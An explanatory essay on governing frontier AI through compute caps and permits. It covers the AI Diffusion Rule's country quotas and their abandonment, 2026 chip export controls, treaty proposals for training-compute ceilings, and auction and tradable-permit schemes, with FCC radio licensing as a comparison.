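A ceiling on each training run makes sense if legislators fear what a single very large model could do. A cap on total computing power is harder to justify on that ground, since carrying out two safe training runs in the same year does not make either one dangerous. A total cap would suit a government that wanted to slow the whole industry, because it would limit the experiments developers run to find better methods. It could also keep the number of large projects low enough for inspectors to monitor.

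Setting the limit on computing power would be very difficult. Radio engineers could estimate how many stations would fit into a band with the equipment of the day, but no measurement of chips shows how much computing power to allow. Officials would have to weigh uncertain risks against the research they would be preventing, while companies with billions of dollars at stake argued for a higher limit.

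The European Union faced this problem with its carbon market, which since 2005 has capped total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, recalls that regulators first issued too many permits and prices crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent. A price near zero shows officials that a cap is too loose, but a high price could mean that the cap is either too tight or about right.

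### The Diffusion Rule's country quotas

The nearest real case is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that controls exports, published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office.

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips or the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. BIS reasoned that every shipment abroad made chips or models more likely to end up in countries such as China. But it also wanted other countries to benefit from AI, and thought American developers might need to build large clusters abroad. It therefore tried to steer the largest clusters to places where theft and smuggling were less likely.

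BIS sorted countries into three groups. The United States and eighteen close allies faced few limits, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost nothing. Most countries fell in between, and BIS gave each a quota to last until the end of 2027.

It counted the quotas in "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

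989 × 16 ≈ 15,824

Each country in the middle group could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Because the quota counted speed instead of the number of chips, a country could not get around it by waiting for faster chips. BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterwards, so early applicants would have had a large advantage.

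Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* lists three new licence exceptions in the rule. One covered shipments to the allies, and another covered chips companies needed to design and make other chips. The third let a buyer in most countries import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using the national quota. A university or a small company would seldom need more.

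Large data-centre companies from the United States and allied countries could apply for a general authorisation instead. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the allied group and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. Because this limit was a percentage, a company that built more at home could also build more abroad. The country quotas were fixed, so they would soon have become small relative to the world's AI computing power. Fifty thousand H100s were about one three-hundredth of the world total at the end of 2025, and will be roughly one eight-hundredth at the end of 2026 if the stock reaches 40 million.

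Even so, a single cluster of 50,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about two months at the speed assumed earlier. A country in the middle group could therefore have used its quota to train a model that counts as "frontier" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

In radio terms, BIS made allocations to countries and would have used licences to assign chips to particular buyers. But it set no limit on the total number of chips, and American companies could still buy as many as the factories could make.

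### Why Commerce dropped the quotas

Exporters were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Kharon, a company that researches trade risks, reports that the Trump administration scrapped the rule 48 hours before that date and called its requirements "burdensome". Commerce also called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States dominant in AI, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Chip companies and allied governments had protested. They had a reasonable case, because a country that has used up its quota of American chips has a strong reason to buy Chinese ones.

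The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect despite the announcement, and that Commerce had only told its staff not to enforce it. GAO concluded that this instruction was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Hoover had done the reverse as Commerce Secretary in the 1920s, when he enforced limits that the law did not contain.

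BIS sent a replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It did not formally rescind most of the old rule until 19 November 2026.

### Chip export rules in late 2026

The November rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned buyers in these countries are exempt, though the exporter has to report the sale (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

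The second new control covers renting. BIS (2026) explained that data centres in third countries let customers remotely use American computing power that they could not lawfully import. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

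Older restrictions on Chinese-owned companies outside China had remained in force. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that these restrictions predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect them.

BIS used a quota again in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it reviews applications to sell certain chips to China. The revision limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. Exporters must also show that these sales will not take factory capacity away from American orders.

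This quota rises with American demand. A company that shipped a million chips to American customers could apply to sell 500,000 to China. If each was as fast as an H100, that would be ten times the import quota the Diffusion Rule would have set for a friendly country in the middle group.

### Ceilings and tiers in treaty proposals

Unlike export quotas, which limit who gets chips, several proposed treaties would limit what anyone may do with them. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that give figures: the one by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table gives the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

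| Proposal (all 2025) | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations; 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 operations | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 operations | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 operations | 10^25 operations | Licence above 10^17 operations a second; ban above 10^19 |
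| Aguirre | 10^27 operations | 10^25 operations | Licence above 10^18 operations a second; ban above 10^20 |

The proposed bans on large training runs set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, chose the lowest limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high could lead to human extinction. Their ban would have stopped the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. A ban at 10^27 would not have stopped any publicly known training run, since the largest, for Grok 4, took about half that.

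Aguirre wants hard limits that are as unambiguous as possible, so that rivals can check on one another. His website, Keep the Future Human, argues that capping training and limiting computing speed together could probably prevent runaway superintelligence, but might still allow some dangerous systems. ControlAI, which Miotti runs, uses the same licensing thresholds in its plan for a national regulator. The plan would prohibit certain abilities, such as surpassing humans at general tasks, however little compute a model had used. It has no ban at 10^27, and it would let a safety board set the thresholds.

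A ceiling also becomes looser as training methods improve. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a model that needs 10^27 operations today would need only 10^24 in less than four years. Scher and colleagues assume a slower threefold gain, but still conclude that a treaty would also have to restrict research, which they admit is "normally a bad idea". Under such a treaty, any training run above 10^22 operations could use only methods on an approved list. Congress limited what people could transmit by radio, but it never stopped engineers from inventing better transmitters.

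The 16-chip limit would enforce the proposed ban better than it would enforce the lower tier. At the speed assumed earlier, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but only eighteen days to reach 10^22. Someone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could therefore exceed the lower threshold without a visit from inspectors.

The lower tier is close to a discretionary licence. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve each run in writing. A technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Its director could change the thresholds at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a council approved it. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Adjustable thresholds solve the problem that Hoover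 had with a fixed statute, but either government could still block a lower ceiling when its own companies were ahead.

None of these ceilings allots shares of computing power, because a country could train any number of models below them. Al Ramiah et al. and Scher et al. also propose capping chip production, which would limit the total computing power available.

### Four ways to hand out shares

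Once a government has capped the total computing power used for training, it has to decide who gets how much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it allows ten units of training a year, each of 10^26 operations, and three companies want twenty units between them. Company A, the largest, wants ten and would pay up to $300 million for each permit to use one unit. Company B wants six and would pay up to $500 million each. Company C, a newcomer, wants four and would pay up to $400 million each.

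| Method | A | B | C | Value of the permissions to their users | Who gains from the scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, with A first | 10 | 0 | 0 | $3.0 billion | A |
| Official gives each half its request | 5 | 3 | 2 | $3.8 billion | All three |
| Auction | 0 | 6 | 4 | $4.6 billion | Mostly the government, which collects $3 billion |
| Tradable permits, free to A | 0 | 6 | 4 | $4.6 billion | Mostly A, which sells its permits for $3 billion to $4 billion |

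Allocating computing power first come, first served is simple, and an Illinois court treated the *Chicago Tribune*'s wavelength in much the same way in 1926. But this method rewards whoever applies fastest, so companies would claim units long before they had any use for them.

An official can consider factors that play no part in a queue, such as how carefully a company tests its models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield suggests letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept regulation. Countries could import such chips only after adopting certified rules. These conditions give companies and countries a reason to cooperate, but if too many qualify, the official still has to choose among them.

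In the auction, A drops out at $300 million, and the others pay that price for each unit. Tradable permits lead to the same allocation even if A receives them all free, because B and C value them more and will buy them. Coase argued that if frequencies are easy to trade, the first owner does not determine their final use. But the first owner does get the money, here at least $3 billion, for a permission that the government created.

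The values in the table measure only what companies would pay, not harm to outsiders. This omission matters less in a carbon market, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. The harm from a training run depends on the developer, so a trade could move compute from a careful developer to a careless one. One company could also buy all ten units and use them to train a single very large model. A tradable cap would therefore also need a limit on the compute used in each run.

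### Proposals for permit markets

Christoph would weight the permits by risk to account for differences between developers. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training over a given period. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards, and a developer with poor ones would need more permits for the same amount of training. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and revenue from auctioning the permits could help poorer countries test models.

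This would give companies a financial reason to be careful, but also give the evaluators great power. Suppose the evaluators in the illustration require B to hold two permits for each unit. B would then pay no more than $250 million for a permit, so C would take four, A would take the other six, and B could not train at all. If they require only 1.5, B would pay up to $333 million, outbid A for six permits, and use them for four units. Nobody can yet measure a developer's safety precisely enough to defend a choice between 1.5 and 2, and B would certainly challenge it.

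Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold. He answers that bank regulators face similar problems when they require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. But banks have long records of loan defaults, while evaluators have no comparable record of disasters caused by AI models.

Larsen and colleagues propose a larger scheme in their scenario "Plan A", quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). Countries would cap the total production of computing power and robots, sell permits to the highest bidder and let permit holders trade them. Governments would share the revenue among everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". The paper compares this to taxing the owners of chips and robots and giving everyone an income from the proceeds. Companies would find the permit fee harder to evade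 than an ordinary tax because they would have to pay it before building anything. A small group would still own the chips and robots.

*Position*, the conference version of *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), proposes reducing the computation used to run models, which would cut emissions and let smaller companies and academics profit from efficient methods. The proposal would do little to stop a developer from training a dangerous model.

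A market in compute does not need a cap. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, wants companies to trade computing power as they trade oil, and argues that this would attract investment. Such a market would increase the supply of compute, whereas a permit scheme is meant to limit it.

### Wheeler's warning about incumbents

Tom Wheeler's experience at the FCC made him wary of any permit in limited supply. In his Brookings article, he writes that the agency oversees more than three million spectrum licences. Broadcasting licences were supposed to encourage competition and a variety of voices as well as prevent interference. He argues that the industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop these conditions. Licences kept rivals out, and their holders used the resulting wealth to gain political influence. He expects a licence for large AI developers to become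 the same kind of "golden ticket".

Wheeler also points out that AI is not scarce in the way the airwaves are, because some models are freely available. A licence open to every qualified developer would therefore exclude fewer companies than a broadcasting licence does. But his argument applies fully to a cap, because a government would then have to turn away even qualified developers. Existing companies would probably ask for the first permits, as broadcasters asked in 1925 for "due consideration" of existing stations.

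An auction reduces the windfall, because the winners pay the public for their permits. It does less to help a newcomer with a good idea and little money, and an established company might buy permits just to keep them from a rival. The government could limit the share that one company may hold, as the FCC limited how many stations a network could own.

It also helps if permits expire, but only if the holder has to compete for a new one. Broadcasting licences have expired after a few years since 1927, but the incumbents Wheeler describes renewed theirs. A permit for a quantity of training is better because the developer uses it up, whereas broadcasting doesn't use up a frequency. A permit to own chips would fall in between, since it would last as long as the chips did.

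The third remedy is to exempt small projects from permits, as Congress left amateurs free to experiment on short waves. How much this helps newcomers depends on where the exemption ends. Scher and colleagues would require no approval below 10^22 operations, but at $2 an hour for an H100, a run of that size costs only about $14,000. An exemption up to 10^26 operations, ten thousand times as much, would let a new company grow large before it needed a permit.

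Wheeler would rather set standards for everyone and have a new agency enforce them. The FCC already sets and enforces standards for devices that give off radio signals, including the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo. Toy makers do not compete for a fixed number of approvals, so an approval has no scarcity value. Standards work well for toys because a laboratory can measure a radio signal directly, but tests of what an AI model can do are much less reliable.
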